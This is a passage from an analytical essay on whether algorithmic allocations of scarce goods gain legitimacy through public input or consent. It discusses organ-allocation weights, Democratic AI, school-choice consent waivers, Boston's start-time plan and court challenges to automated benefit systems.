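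How much this matters depends on what the charity needed permission for. A recipient organisation can turn down a delivery, a volunteer can leave a trip for someone else, and the dispatcher can ignore the ranking. An organisation that now gets less food has lost something it wanted, but unlike Ana, who may have an award that runs until spring, it had no existing award. The vote helped the charity use its existing discretion better. A council that used the same method to cut existing awards would not gain any new power over them by carefully building 23 models.

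### Turning comparisons into weights for organs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national waiting lists in the United States under federal law, has also asked people to compare priorities in pairs. In March 2023 it began ranking lung patients by a single score, an approach it calls continuous distribution. The score adds up weighted points for medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant, the difficulty of moving the organ and several other considerations. To help set the weights, the network invited patients, donor families, transplant professionals and the public to say which consideration in each pair mattered more, and by how much.

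The analytic hierarchy process turns such answers into weights. Suppose someone thinks that urgency matters twice as much as survival, and survival three times as much as travel. If she is consistent, she will say that urgency matters six times as much as travel, and her weights will be 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If she says four times instead, her answers conflict. The method then multiplies each consideration's three ratios (with itself and with the other two) and takes the cube root. This gives 2 for urgency (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), and about 1.14 for survival and 0.44 for travel. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, the weights are 56, 32 and 12.

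Changing the weights can change who gets a lung. Suppose one patient scores 90 for urgency and 40 for survival, another scores 50 and 90, and both score the same for travel. If urgency counts for 60 per cent and survival for 30, the first patient leads by 66 points to 57, before travel is added. If the weights are 40 and 50 per cent instead, the second leads by 65 to 56.

The public's comparisons were only one input to the weights. A committee considered them alongside simulations of how different weights would work out, and the network's board approved the policy. A patient can decline a particular lung but cannot ask for a different formula, and anyone who joined the list afterwards had no part in the exercise. So if a patient who ranks lower under the new score has a duty to accept it, that duty comes mainly from the law that gives the network its task. The exercise gave the board better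 reasons for its choice and a way to explain them to patients.

Somebody also has to decide which considerations people may compare. Das describes a proposal for kidney patients in which the public says which attributes should count before their weights are estimated. This gives people more influence, but it can also let in prejudice. Das gives the example of a Seattle committee that decided who would receive dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on judgements of social worth that favoured people with money. If residents thought that retired professionals deserved more care than retired cleaners, a program trained on their comparisons would learn the same preference.

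### A rule trained to win votes

Software can also be trained to maximise votes. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a program to design a redistribution rule that people would vote for. In their game, one of four players receives 10 coins each round and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the players.

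The program's rule competed with three others. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally, so a player can keep her own coins and still get a share of what everyone else contributed. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule bases each player's payout on the fraction of her coins that she contributed, so giving 2 out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10.

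The researchers recorded people playing the game, then trained simulated players to play and vote like them. A reinforcement-learning program searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. New groups of people then played ten rounds under that rule and ten under a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again. The program's rule won 66.2 per cent of 776 votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent of 740 against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent of 1,744 against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games it got 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, too close to half to count as a win or a defeat.

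The program's winning rule mostly rewarded the fraction of their money that players contributed, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players to divide the fund, paying them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3 per cent of 244 new players preferred the program's rule to the former players' divisions.

The players had agreed to take part for up to £8, knew after the practice rounds that they would be voting, and had tried both rules before they chose. The vote also worked as a lottery. If three of the four players wanted one rule, the group played it with a probability of 75 per cent, so the player in the minority still had a chance of getting her way. Nobody could propose a third rule, but a player who lost had joined the game knowing how the rule would be chosen. That is close to the agreement on rules that Buchanan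 and Tullock wanted, and it is probably enough to bind her for the remaining four rounds.

Participants' input in the study by Koster and colleagues would not bind a taxpayer if a government adopted the same rule. The researchers say that their method is for research, not a recipe for using AI in public life. They also warn that it could favour majorities at the expense of minorities, and suggest changing the objective to protect minorities, as laws often do.

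A further experiment shows why the problem was mild in their game. They trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players had unequal numbers of coins, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who could outvote the richer one. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone with less, and 57.2 per cent of voters preferred the original rule. To win votes, a rule therefore had to keep the richer player willing to contribute.

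Ana has nothing like this to withhold. Ben and Cara gain from the move to (2, 4, 4), so it would win by two votes to one if each resident voted for their own hours. (0, 5, 5) would beat the present allocation by the same margin. Counting only votes would therefore give no reason to prefer the proposal that leaves Ana two hours.

### Provably fair, but missing something

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) studied software whose results meet mathematical definitions of fairness. They used Spliddit, a free website that divides things like rent, chores and goods. Its rent divisions are envy-free, meaning no housemate would prefer another's room at that room's rent.

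Suppose two students share a flat that costs 1,000 dollars a month. The first values the large room at 700 and the small one at 300, and the second values them at 600 and 400. If the first takes the large room for 650 and the second takes the small one for 350, each pays 50 less than her room is worth to her. If they swapped rooms and rents, each would pay 50 more than her new room is worth to her, so neither envies the other. The calculation assumes that each student wants only the best deal for herself. If the second student has just lost her job and the first would gladly pay 750, the first cannot tell the website about the job loss, or that the extra 100 dollars is a kindness and not part of the room's value to her.

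In Lee and Baykal's first study, 55 people in groups of two to five used Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or the credit for winning a game. About 30 per cent thought their own result was less than fair, and 36 per cent thought the group's result was. They said the software did not allow for altruism, how group members treat one another, or ideas of fairness other than those built into it. Some also had trouble turning what they wanted into numbers. Only a few participants had known each other before, so people who had shared a flat for years might well have found that the software left out more.

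Their second study had groups divide real chores in a kitchen laboratory, either with Spliddit or by talking. People judged the divisions fairer when they reached them by talking, although this depended on their power within the group and their knowledge of programming. The interviews suggest this was because talking made people responsible for the outcome and let each group settle what fairness meant to it.

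None of these ratings shows whether anybody was bound. If housemates agree to accept whatever Spliddit proposes, one who later thinks her share unfair has still accepted the procedure. A group may also be pleased with a discussion in which the most forceful member talked everyone else round. But in an ordinary conversation, a housemate who dislikes the proposal can say no and explain, and the others have to answer her, whereas someone who moves sliders on a website can only supply data. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) addresses this difference by studying how to give people control over the outcome of a division as well as more transparency about it. Such control is much closer to a decision right than a slider is.

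### The case for asking anyway

A council's thousands of residents will never all agree on how much an hour of care is worth, but somebody has to set a value. If residents don't, an official or a supplier will. Neither has a better claim to decide than residents do, and both usually know less about what it is like to depend on a carer. Elected councillors do have a better claim, but they cannot debate every weight in a program. Stone and Mittelstadt would have legislatures set the limits and leave the details to others. For some of those details, a panel of residents seems a better choice than a software company.

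Suppose the council votes in public to let a panel set the weights for next year's awards, gives every resident an equal chance of a seat, and keeps the power to reject the result. The panel then has a mandate that it could not have given itself. If Ana dislikes the weights, she still has some reason to go along with them, as a citizen on the losing side of a fair election does, because she had the same chance as everyone else to affect the result. Simmons would object that she never consented to majority rule, but his objection applies equally to the council, so it gives Ana no special reason to prefer weights that a supplier chose.

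The argument about authorisation depends on the vote in the council and on equal influence. A survey that a supplier runs to improve its product has neither, however many people answer it. Shirali and colleagues cite other researchers' warnings about "participation washing", in which designers advertise participation that was deceptive or never really agreed to. Asking people can still do some good in such cases, but that doesn't give them a reason to obey the result. For example, it might have warned officials in Boston that the community would resist the school start times their software produced.

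The options put to a vote need as much attention as the vote itself. Webb, Davoust and colleagues (2019), in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, asked 106 people to choose among five methods of assigning 48 students to courses. Two of the methods made the worst-off student as satisfied as possible, and these received 77 per cent of the choices. There was no consensus on a single method, even after long focus-group discussions. All five methods worked from students' ratings, and none was a lottery or let students trade places afterwards. A council that ran a survey like this could fairly report that residents want to protect whoever does worst, but not that they want its software, because the survey gave them no option to reject it.

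Webb and colleagues also found that participants gave more priority to students with high grades when the places were in medical specialisms that would shape a career than when they were in an elective worth 5 per cent of a year's credit. The fact that people authorised certain weights for one purpose is therefore poor evidence that they would accept them for another. If Ana's neighbours set the value of an hour for deciding new awards, the council should not reuse that value to cut existing ones.

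## What happens when an allocation algorithm asks for consent?

A resident can help choose an objective without agreeing to what the software does with it. Economists who design school admissions have an algorithm that involves something closer to agreement. Before anyone is assigned, each family chooses whether to let the algorithm ignore their child's priority at a school when that priority cannot get the child a place. Researchers have measured how many people consent and how their answers affect everyone's places.

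### Deferred acceptance

New York, Boston and many other districts assign school places by deferred acceptance, a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Families rank the schools, and each school ranks students by priority, which may depend on siblings, distance or a lottery. In every round, each student without a place applies to the highest school on her list that has not yet rejected her. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest, even if it kept them in an earlier round. The places become final when a round passes without a rejection.

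Suppose three schools have one seat each. Student 1 ranks them B, A, C, student 2 ranks them A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them A, C, B. School A's priority order is 1, 3, 2 and school B's is 2, 1, 3. School C's order does not matter here.

| Round | Applications | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to B, 2 and 3 to A | 3 | 1 | – | 2 |
| 2 | 2 to B | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |
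| 3 | 1 to A | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 4 | 3 to C | 1 | 2 | 3 | Nobody |

Students 1 and 2 each get the place that the other wanted most. The district does not swap their places because school A would then admit student 2 over student 3, who has higher priority there and would still want the seat. Economists call student 3's complaint justified envy. Deferred acceptance never produces it if families report their preferences truthfully, and no family can get a better place by misreporting them.

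The drawback is that some students miss out on schools they prefer and could have attended without making any other student worse off. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites an estimate that this happened to about 4,300 students in New York's 2006–7 high school match.

### A priority that helps nobody

In 2010 Onur Kesten traced this waste to priorities like student 3's. When she applies to A in the first round, she pushes out student 2. Student 2 then pushes student 1 out of B, and student 1 pushes student 3 out of A. Student 3's priority over student 2 doesn't benefit her, but it keeps the other two students from getting their first choices. Kesten called a student in this position an interrupter.

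His efficiency-adjusted version runs deferred acceptance and finds the last round in which a school rejects an interrupter who has consented to a waiver. It deletes that school from her list, runs deferred acceptance again, and repeats this until no consenting interrupter remains. If student 3 has consented, the algorithm deletes school A from her list. Student 1 then applies to B, student 2 to A and student 3 to C, and everyone keeps that place. If student 3 has refused, the result is the same as before, and she still gets C.

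Nobody can tell who the interrupters are until the algorithm has run, so the district has to ask every family for consent in advance. The algorithm treats their answers as constraints and respects the priority of anyone who has not waived it, no matter how many other students would gain from violating it.

### The same places by a swap

Students 1 and 2 could also get their first choices by trading places afterwards. The final assignment would be the same as with student 3's waiver, but student 3 would have had no say in it. In this example, a trade and a waiver differ only in how the assignment came about, as do (2, 4, 4) with Ana's agreement and (2, 4, 4) without it.

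A court in Amsterdam ruled in 2015 that students could not swap their school places, which the city had assigned using a form of deferred acceptance with lottery numbers. One reason was that a student with a poor lottery number could use a swap to get past a student with a better one, which would undermine equal opportunity. The other was that families who expected to trade would rank popular schools they did not want, to have something to bargain with, reducing the chances of families who ranked honestly.

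A waiver answers the court's first reason, since the student who is passed over has agreed to it. But Cerrone and colleagues point out, in discussing trades, that authorities give priority to siblings or neighbours for policy reasons and do not intend students to control these criteria. Kesten's algorithm therefore needs the authority to let families waive their priorities, as well as the family's consent.

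### How many people agree

Cerrone and colleagues tested the waiver with 500 participants, recruited mainly through the University of Bonn. Five people at a time competed for five schools with one seat each, and earned from 25 points for their first choice down to 3 for their last. They played 20 rounds and knew everyone's preferences and priorities. One group used plain deferred acceptance. In the opt-in version, participants could consent to the waiver in each round. In the opt-out version, they could object to it, and silence counted as consent. In the enforced version, participants had no choice, and the software removed the interrupters' priorities. The researchers told everyone in the three waiver groups that the waiver would never affect their own place but might improve somebody else's.

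| Version | Consent rate | Efficient results | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Not asked | 6.04% | 43.88% |
| Opt-in waiver | 52.00% | 43.93% | 70.93% |
| Opt-out waiver | 55.29% | 54.79% | 68.17% |
| Enforced waiver | Not asked | 80.42% | 62.20% |

A result counts as efficient here if nobody could have had a better place without somebody else having a worse one.

Nearly half the answers in the opt-in version were refusals, although consenting could not worsen a participant's own place. Some participants said they had forgotten to tick the box, or were testing whether their place really stayed the same. Others said they refused because the rest of the group seemed reluctant. Cerrone and colleagues think distrust of the mechanism is a likelier explanation than spite. Consent started very high and fell steeply over the first nine rounds, so a one-time survey might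 have shown much more willingness. A district that assumed consent because consenting was harmless would have been wrong about a large share of these answers.

The default made little difference. The gap of 3.29 points between opt-in and opt-out was significant in a simple test (p = 0.018), but not in a regression that accounts for repeated answers from the same people. The gap was wider in the last ten rounds, at 57.00 against 52.21 per cent, and Cerrone and colleagues suspect that the default might matter more over time. Even if it did, the extra consent would come from people who stayed silent rather than people who actively agreed.

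Enforcing the waiver raised the share of efficient results by about 36 percentage points compared with opt-in, but lowered the share of truthful rankings by almost 9 points. Participants may have resented losing the option to refuse, or may have used their rankings as the only remaining way to influence the result. The experiment suggests that removing one choice can change how people make their remaining choices, but it can't separate these explanations, and the drop in truthfulness compared with the opt-out version was only marginally significant.

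People ranked schools more truthfully under every version of the waiver than under plain deferred acceptance. This was the most surprising result. Kesten's algorithm lacks the guarantee that misreporting never helps, so there was no theoretical reason to expect more truthful rankings. Cerrone and colleagues repeated the comparison with 470 more people in two markets where some participants could gain by misreporting. Truthful rankings were again more common with the opt-in waiver, at 70.29 per cent against 54.65 per cent in one market and 64.36 per cent against 55.04 per cent in the other. Consent rates in the two markets were 48.11 and 54.41 per cent.

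### Parents rank the schools

*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) reports what it describes as the first laboratory experiment on school choice with parents. It recruited 324 parents from the Colchester area of England, and 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 seats at seven schools. Each person ranked the schools once, with only partial information about the other participants, and was paid between £2 and £55.

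Parents ranked truthfully only 26 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance and 29 per cent under Kesten's version, a difference that could easily be chance. Kesten's version produced an efficient result in 2.6 per cent of markets, compared with almost none under deferred acceptance, but that difference was not significant either. Under Kesten's version, the average position of parents' assigned places on their lists improved only from 2.84 to 2.74, while the share of parents with justified envy, measured by their true preferences, rose from 14 to 29 per cent.

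The two experiments produced different results on whether Kesten's version makes people more truthful and how much it improves their places in practice. Freer and colleagues assumed that everybody had consented rather than asking them, partly because this made the method simpler to explain, so the experiments do not conflict on consent.

Freer and colleagues attribute most of the gap in efficiency to truthfulness. When they replaced some of the parents' rankings with true ones, so that 70 per cent were truthful, 33 per cent of markets became efficient. When 90 per cent were truthful, 72 per cent of markets did. That is a large effect, but other factors must matter too, because in the enforced version that Cerrone and colleagues tested, 80 per cent of results were efficient with only 62 per cent of rankings truthful. The larger groups and thinner information are obvious candidates. The results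 with parents are probably the better guide for a real district, where families apply once and know little about their rivals.

A district can promise only that consenting won't worsen a family's placement, given the rankings that everyone has submitted. The district's choice of method can still leave the family worse off. In the experiment, 27 per cent of parents under Kesten's version got a worse place because of their own misreporting, compared with 13 per cent under deferred acceptance, and nobody gained by misreporting under either method. Families can use the waiver form to decide whether to waive their priorities, but they have no say over which method the district uses.

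### Getting more from each permission

Kesten's algorithm does not always make the best use of the permissions it has. In *Maximum Implementable Improvements over Deferred Acceptance*, Knipe and Ortega (2025) draw an arrow from each student to every student whose place she prefers to her own. Any closed loop of arrows is a trade that makes everyone in it better off. In the example, students 1 and 2 point at each other. Student 3 points at student 1, but nobody wants student 3's place, so no trade can include her.

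They prove that for any number of students n above four, there are cases in which n − 1 students could gain but Kesten's algorithm helps only two. With 101 students, for example, it might help two when 100 could have gained. Their method chooses the set of separate trading loops that helps the most students, given who has consented. Consenting still never gives anyone a worse place. A larger set of trades can also need fewer permissions from students who, like student 3, get nothing in return. But the method may leave more students with justified envy, and families can manipulate it.

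In *Justifiable Priority Violations*, Ortega and Arribillaga (2026) prove that no method can leave everyone at least as well off as under deferred acceptance while also guaranteeing that the result is efficient whenever the permissions given are enough for that, that no improvement the permissions allow is left unused, and that consent never harms the person who gives it. In their example, a student gets her second choice if she refuses consent. If she consents, her permission and two others make an efficient result possible, but it would give her only her third choice. A district that tells families consent will never harm them must therefore sometimes leave a permission unused.

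Refusals have a large effect. Ortega and Arribillaga applied several methods to the preferences of 64,893 applicants to Chilean schools and set the consent rate at 52 per cent, the rate from the opt-in experiment.

| Method | Primary: students who gain | Primary: priorities overridden | Secondary: students who gain | Secondary: priorities overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesten's, everyone consents | 720 | 2,597 | 2,897 | 9,262 |
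| Kesten's, 52% consent | 47 | 39 | 144 | 98 |
| Ortega and Arribillaga's, nobody asked | 349 | 1,020 | 412 | 569 |

When about half the applicants refuse, roughly 94 per cent of the gains disappear, partly because a single improvement may need several people's permission. If four people must agree and each does so with a probability of 0.52, all four agree only about 7 per cent of the time. The comparison assumes that families rank schools truthfully, which the experiment with parents gives reason to doubt, and that Chilean parents would consent as often as the participants in a German experiment did.

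### Improvements that need no permission

The last row of the table comes from a method that does not ask students for consent. Ortega and Arribillaga argue that overriding a student's priority is justifiable if the change also gave her a better place, or if no change could have helped her without leaving somebody worse off than under deferred acceptance. In their view, a student has grounds for complaint only if she gained nothing from the change the district chose but could have gained from another that also left nobody worse off.

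Suppose Mia is willing to trade school places with either Leo or Nora, and both want her place. Nora has higher priority than Leo at Mia's school. If Mia trades with Leo, Nora can fairly object that the district passed over her, since Mia would also have traded with her. Leo would have no such complaint if Mia traded with Nora, because Nora was ahead of him.

For each school that turned away students who could still gain, the basic version of their method finds the one of those students who ranks highest in the school's order. The school then points to the school where that student now has a place. Every school points to exactly one other, so following the arrows eventually leads round in a circle, and the students along it trade places. In the three-student example, A picks out student 2 and points to B, while B picks out student 1 and points to A, so the two students trade. A longer version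 then looks for further trades, and may override the priorities of students who have already gained. Neither version always reaches an efficient result, because in some cases every efficient result would give somebody a justified complaint.

This is no longer consent, because student 3 can write to the district refusing the waiver and student 2 will still take the seat at A. Ortega and Arribillaga say that whether a violation is justifiable does not depend on permissions granted in advance, although at one point they also describe their approach as treating consent as "an endogenous constraint". Their method tests whether a complaint would be reasonable. A designer can apply this test, like the one Rubel and colleagues proposed for scoring teachers, without asking anyone.

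Student 3's consent may be unnecessary if passing her over does not wrong her. If her priority at A is only a means of getting into A, she loses nothing, because it was never going to get her in. If it is a promise that A will not admit anyone with lower priority while she wants the seat, the district has broken that promise, even though she would have gone to C anyway. The Amsterdam court's first reason against swaps suggests that it saw lottery numbers as this kind of promise. Ortega and Arribillaga's rule might still fare better in that court than private swaps did, because a public body would apply it to everyone.

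Another approach leaves the decision to the schools. In *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments* (2026), each school has an original priority order, such as one based on exam marks, and an adjusted order that reflects policies such as affirmative action. These orders determine which priorities the method may override. If A's adjusted order puts student 2 above student 3, a complaint based only on exam marks does not block the improvement. The permission comes from whoever had the authority to adjust the order, not from student 3.

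### The law in Flanders

In 2019 the Flemish Ministry of Education became the first public authority to try to put Kesten's algorithm into practice. According to Cerrone and colleagues, by January 2024 the ministry was waiting for a legal reform before it could begin. In 2026 Freer and colleagues still described the algorithm as a candidate for use in Flanders, which suggests that the ministry had not yet started using it.

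The decree that prompted the attempt forbids a final assignment in which two students each hold a place at a school the other prefers. Students 1 and 2 end up in that position if student 3 refuses the waiver. Every assignment that avoids this violates somebody's priority, so on a literal reading of the decree, a Flemish district could not let student 3's refusal stand in this case. The enforced waiver would satisfy the decree. Cerrone and colleagues also expect it to be the easiest version to introduce, but a district that chose it should not tell families that they had consented.

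### When saying yes has a price

All these methods start from deferred acceptance and leave nobody worse off than it would. Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix*, show that if every school gives disadvantaged students lower priority than all others, no efficient adjustment of this kind changes how many disadvantaged students any school admits. A trade between the groups would need an advantaged student who preferred a disadvantaged student's seat to her own. But she would have had priority for that seat, so deferred acceptance would already have given it to her. Schools that are segregated under deferred acceptance therefore stay segregated, whichever students consent.

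Inequality can also persist when students are asked for consent. In an example with six students and six schools, deferred acceptance gives the first student her first choice, the second student her second, and so on to the sixth, who gets her last. Another assignment would give five of them their first choice and one her second. No waiver can produce it, because the first student would have to accept her second choice and, unlike student 3 in the earlier example, she needs her priority to keep her seat. If she listed her second choice first, the other five would all get their first choices.

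Ana is in the first student's position. The move to (2, 4, 4) helps Ben and Cara because she gives up two hours, so the council can't tell her that she will lose nothing by agreeing. The consent rates in the experiments are therefore weak evidence of how many people in her position would agree. If people refused nearly half the time when they gained nothing by refusing, the council has no reason to assume that she would agree.

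The council could use a waiver for the times of visits. Suppose Ana and Ben would each prefer the other's morning slot, and Cara has a priority for one of those slots that can never get her the slot itself. The council could ask Cara to waive her priority so that they could swap, and truthfully promise that her own visits would stay the same. It could even ask when she first applied for care, before anyone knew whether the question would arise, because she would risk nothing by agreeing. But a box on the same form that let the council cut her hours whenever others needed them more would expose her to a loss she couldn't estimate.

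## How have the public and the courts judged automated allocations?

Few public bodies that use allocation software ask individuals for their consent. They consult people, publish the result and then find out, as Boston's public schools did in 16 days, whether the public will accept it and whether a court will uphold it.

### Boston's start times

In 2017 Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. In a survey of thousands of parents and staff, the most popular start was between 8:00 and 8:30. The district could not offer that to everyone because each bus serves several schools in turn, so starting them all together would have needed far more buses. Good start times were therefore scarce. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* reports that 73 per cent of secondary students began at or before 8:00, which paediatricians consider too early,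 and that a third of elementary pupils finished after 4:00, so some walked home in the dark.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the district's contest to redesign its bus system. The team's algorithm planned bus routes, so it could also estimate what any set of start times would cost. The team and the district then also sought later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children, protection for special education and a fairer spread of start times, all without raising the budget.

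The plan did very well on these measures. It would have cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33 to 15 per cent, and raised the share of secondary students starting after 8:00 from 27 to more than 94 per cent. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* describes how the district checked for racial equity. Under the existing schedule, white students were the only group whose most common start time was between 8:00 and 9:00, and only 39 per cent of them started then. Under the plan, about 54 per cent of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have started between those hours.

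To achieve this, the district had to change the start times of 105 schools, 84 per cent of the total. Seventeen elementary schools would have moved by two hours or more, some of them from 9:30 to 7:15. The district had consulted for 18 months, held 17 meetings and reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. On 6 December 2017 the School Committee, which governs the schools, approved the policy unanimously.

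After families saw the times for their own schools, more than 8,000 people signed a petition against them. About 200 opponents came to a committee meeting, some with signs reading "Families over algorithms". Five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, and the council's president, Michelle Wu, said she would vote against the schools' budget if the times went ahead. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the times.

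### What Boston's families had agreed to

Families could not have consented to these times through the consultation, because nobody had shown them the times. One father told the Mission Hill Gazette (*BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community*) that other parents remembered only general questions, such as whether they would favour an earlier start. A parent whose school began at 9:30 could easily say yes with 8:30 in mind. If the district read that answer as support for 7:15, it made the same mistake the council would make by recording Ana's offer to give up one hour as a plain "yes". The father's account is second-hand, but the district's own survey also gave it no reason to think parents wanted 7:15.

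Opinions differ on who was objecting. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito writes that he signed a newspaper article criticising the city, but had second thoughts after the MIT researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, while white families made up about 15 per cent of the school system. He came to think that many protesters were defending an advantage, and that people who understood the new schedule's aims would have considered it an improvement overall.

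That explanation leaves out the Boston branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which also opposed the plan. It argued that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with fixed hours, so they would find it harder to deal with a school day that ended at 1:15 or to pay for care afterwards. If so, the district's equity measure was incomplete, because it counted how many students in each group got a good start time but not how much a bad one would burden their families. The district could have fixed this with a better measure. The loss one mother described to the Gazette would have been harder to measure. She had chosen her children's school partly for its late start, because their father worked nights and saw them in the mornings.

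None of this shows that the School Committee lacked the right to set the times, since families had no veto and a public body may make unpopular decisions within its power. But the plan lacked descriptive legitimacy. The protest also worked partly through ordinary politics, since Wu, an elected official, threatened to vote against the schools' budget. The Regulatory Review points out that families with unusual problems also had no procedure for asking the district to look at their cases. The seventeen meetings did not make up for this because they were about general aims.

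The district kept the new bus routes, which removed nearly 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. It dropped the new start times, which would have saved as much as $15 million more and been spread more fairly. The team could have rerun the program with more weight on keeping schools near their existing times, but the result would have been less equal.

### San Francisco tries again

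Two members of the Boston team, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later worked on the same problem in San Francisco with Zhen Lian. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches, the San Francisco district contacted him in December 2020. The district had 133 schools with as many as 18 start times, and a new state law barred high schools from starting before 8:30.

This time the researchers looked for a range of schedules rather than a single best one. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which let the program produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it took in Boston. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand that the district could afford, then built an online spreadsheet where district officials could tick the constraints they cared about and see the best schedules that remained. By April 2021 the district had assigned every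 school a start time of 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, saving nearly 5.5 million dollars a year. In a survey of elementary school parents and staff a year later, a majority approved.

The tool changed what the officials could decide. In Boston, they stated their aims and received a schedule, so they had to accept or reject its balance of sleep, cost and disruption. In San Francisco, they could rule out a two-hour shift, see how that affected the bus budget, and change their minds before any family heard about it.

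*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) says that Boston's attempt failed because people felt excluded, and concludes that giving optimisation tools to those affected can greatly help adoption. Comparing Boston with San Francisco is not enough to support that conclusion by itself, because so much else differed between the two cities. San Francisco had to change its school start times to comply with the law, whereas Boston's plan was voluntary. San Francisco's schools were also teaching online because of the pandemic, so families had no current bus and childcare routines to lose when the buildings reopened. San Francisco might therefore have succeeded even with Boston's method.

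It is also unclear how many of the people affected used the tool. *Let's Have a Conversation* lists parents and principals among its users, but UVA Darden describes it as a tool for policymakers. If officials did most of the exploring, the San Francisco case is better evidence for giving officials more control over software than for giving families more control. Parents who approved of the start times in the later survey, after living with them for a year, had not necessarily authorised them beforehand. The district would also have kept its legal power over start times if most parents had disapproved.

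### Judging the result or the decision-maker

Approval of an allocation is hard to interpret because people may be rating the result rather than how it was reached. Marco Lünich and Kimon Kieslich tested for this in *Exploring the Roles of Trust and Social Group Preference* (2022), a survey experiment on COVID-19 vaccines with 1,602 people in Germany. Each respondent read about a decision, made by either people or an algorithm, to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first.

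Respondents' ratings of legitimacy depended on whether they wanted the favoured group to have priority and on how much they trusted algorithmic systems in general. Lünich and Kieslich had expected the first effect to vary with the kind of decision-maker and with people's trust in it, but found no sign that it did.

A health ministry could use findings like these to predict which decisions will meet resistance, but not to determine whether it had the right to make them. Suppose the law lets the ministry set the order of vaccination, and doctors give prisoners priority because infections spread quickly in crowded cells. If the public dislikes prisoners, the rating will be low, but the ministry will have the same authority as when it vaccinates teachers. A council could also raise its rating by moving hours from unpopular residents to popular ones. Moreover, participants in the experiment judged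 an imaginary decision, and people who lose a real place in a queue may care much more about who made the decision.

### Home care in Arkansas

Courts decide whether an allocation is lawful, however popular or unpopular surveys show it to be. The closest case to Ana's comes from Arkansas, where the state pays for carers to help disabled and frail older people live at home. Until 2016, nurses' assessments determined how many hours each person received. The Arkansas Department of Human Services then introduced an algorithm that sorts people into "resource utilization groups", each with its own allowance of hours.

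Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would take Ana from 4 hours a week to about 2.3. The recipients argued that the department had never properly told the public what it was going to do, so they did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate.

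On 14 May 2018 the circuit court agreed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* reports the court's holding that the department had not given the notice state law required, because its notice of the new rule did not mention the specific nature and significance of the change in how it would assess people. The court barred the department from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had adopted the rule properly.

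The department responded with an emergency rule that would have let it resume at once. Judge Wendell Griffen blocked that too, a week after his first ruling. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that he reasoned that the rule probably did not meet the legal requirements for an emergency, and that without his order the recipients would probably lose hours before they could comment.

Recipients were eventually able to comment on the rules but not to decide them. Some told legislators that the algorithm had left them with too little care, and two committees recommended against the department's rules, but a subcommittee cleared them. Its chairman, Kim Hammer, said the algorithm "is not the system we want", according to Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*. The circuit court later found that the department had properly adopted a new rule, and lifted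 its ban. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Womack (2019) dismissed the department's appeal because there was no longer a live dispute. A week later the same court reversed a finding that the department had been in contempt, holding that the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of the original ban, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

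The recipients won the right not to have their hours cut under a rule the department had adopted improperly, but not a right to their old hours. Once the department had given notice and considered the comments, this argument could not stop it from making the same cuts.

### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Polish job centres began using a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could receive, so two people who wanted the same training might get different answers. Critics faulted the system's accuracy and secrecy, but the successful legal challenge was about who had written the rules.

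Poland's parliament passed a statute that allowed job centres to use profiling but left a minister to decide by regulation which personal data they would use. The country's human rights commissioner challenged this before the Constitutional Tribunal, which held in June 2018 (case K 53/16) that the constitution required parliament to specify the data in a statute. The government ended the profiling the following year.

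Parliament could have copied the minister's list of data into a statute without changing anyone's profile. The Tribunal's objection would also have applied equally to a questionnaire that sorted everyone perfectly. The case is therefore a real example of the point about Ben's brother, who ran the council's program at home and got the same answer.

### Bank checks in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have less than 624 rand a month in income or financial support. More than 8 million people receive it. Applicants must apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency automatically checks their income and financial support by looking them up in government databases and asking banks how much money came into their accounts that month.

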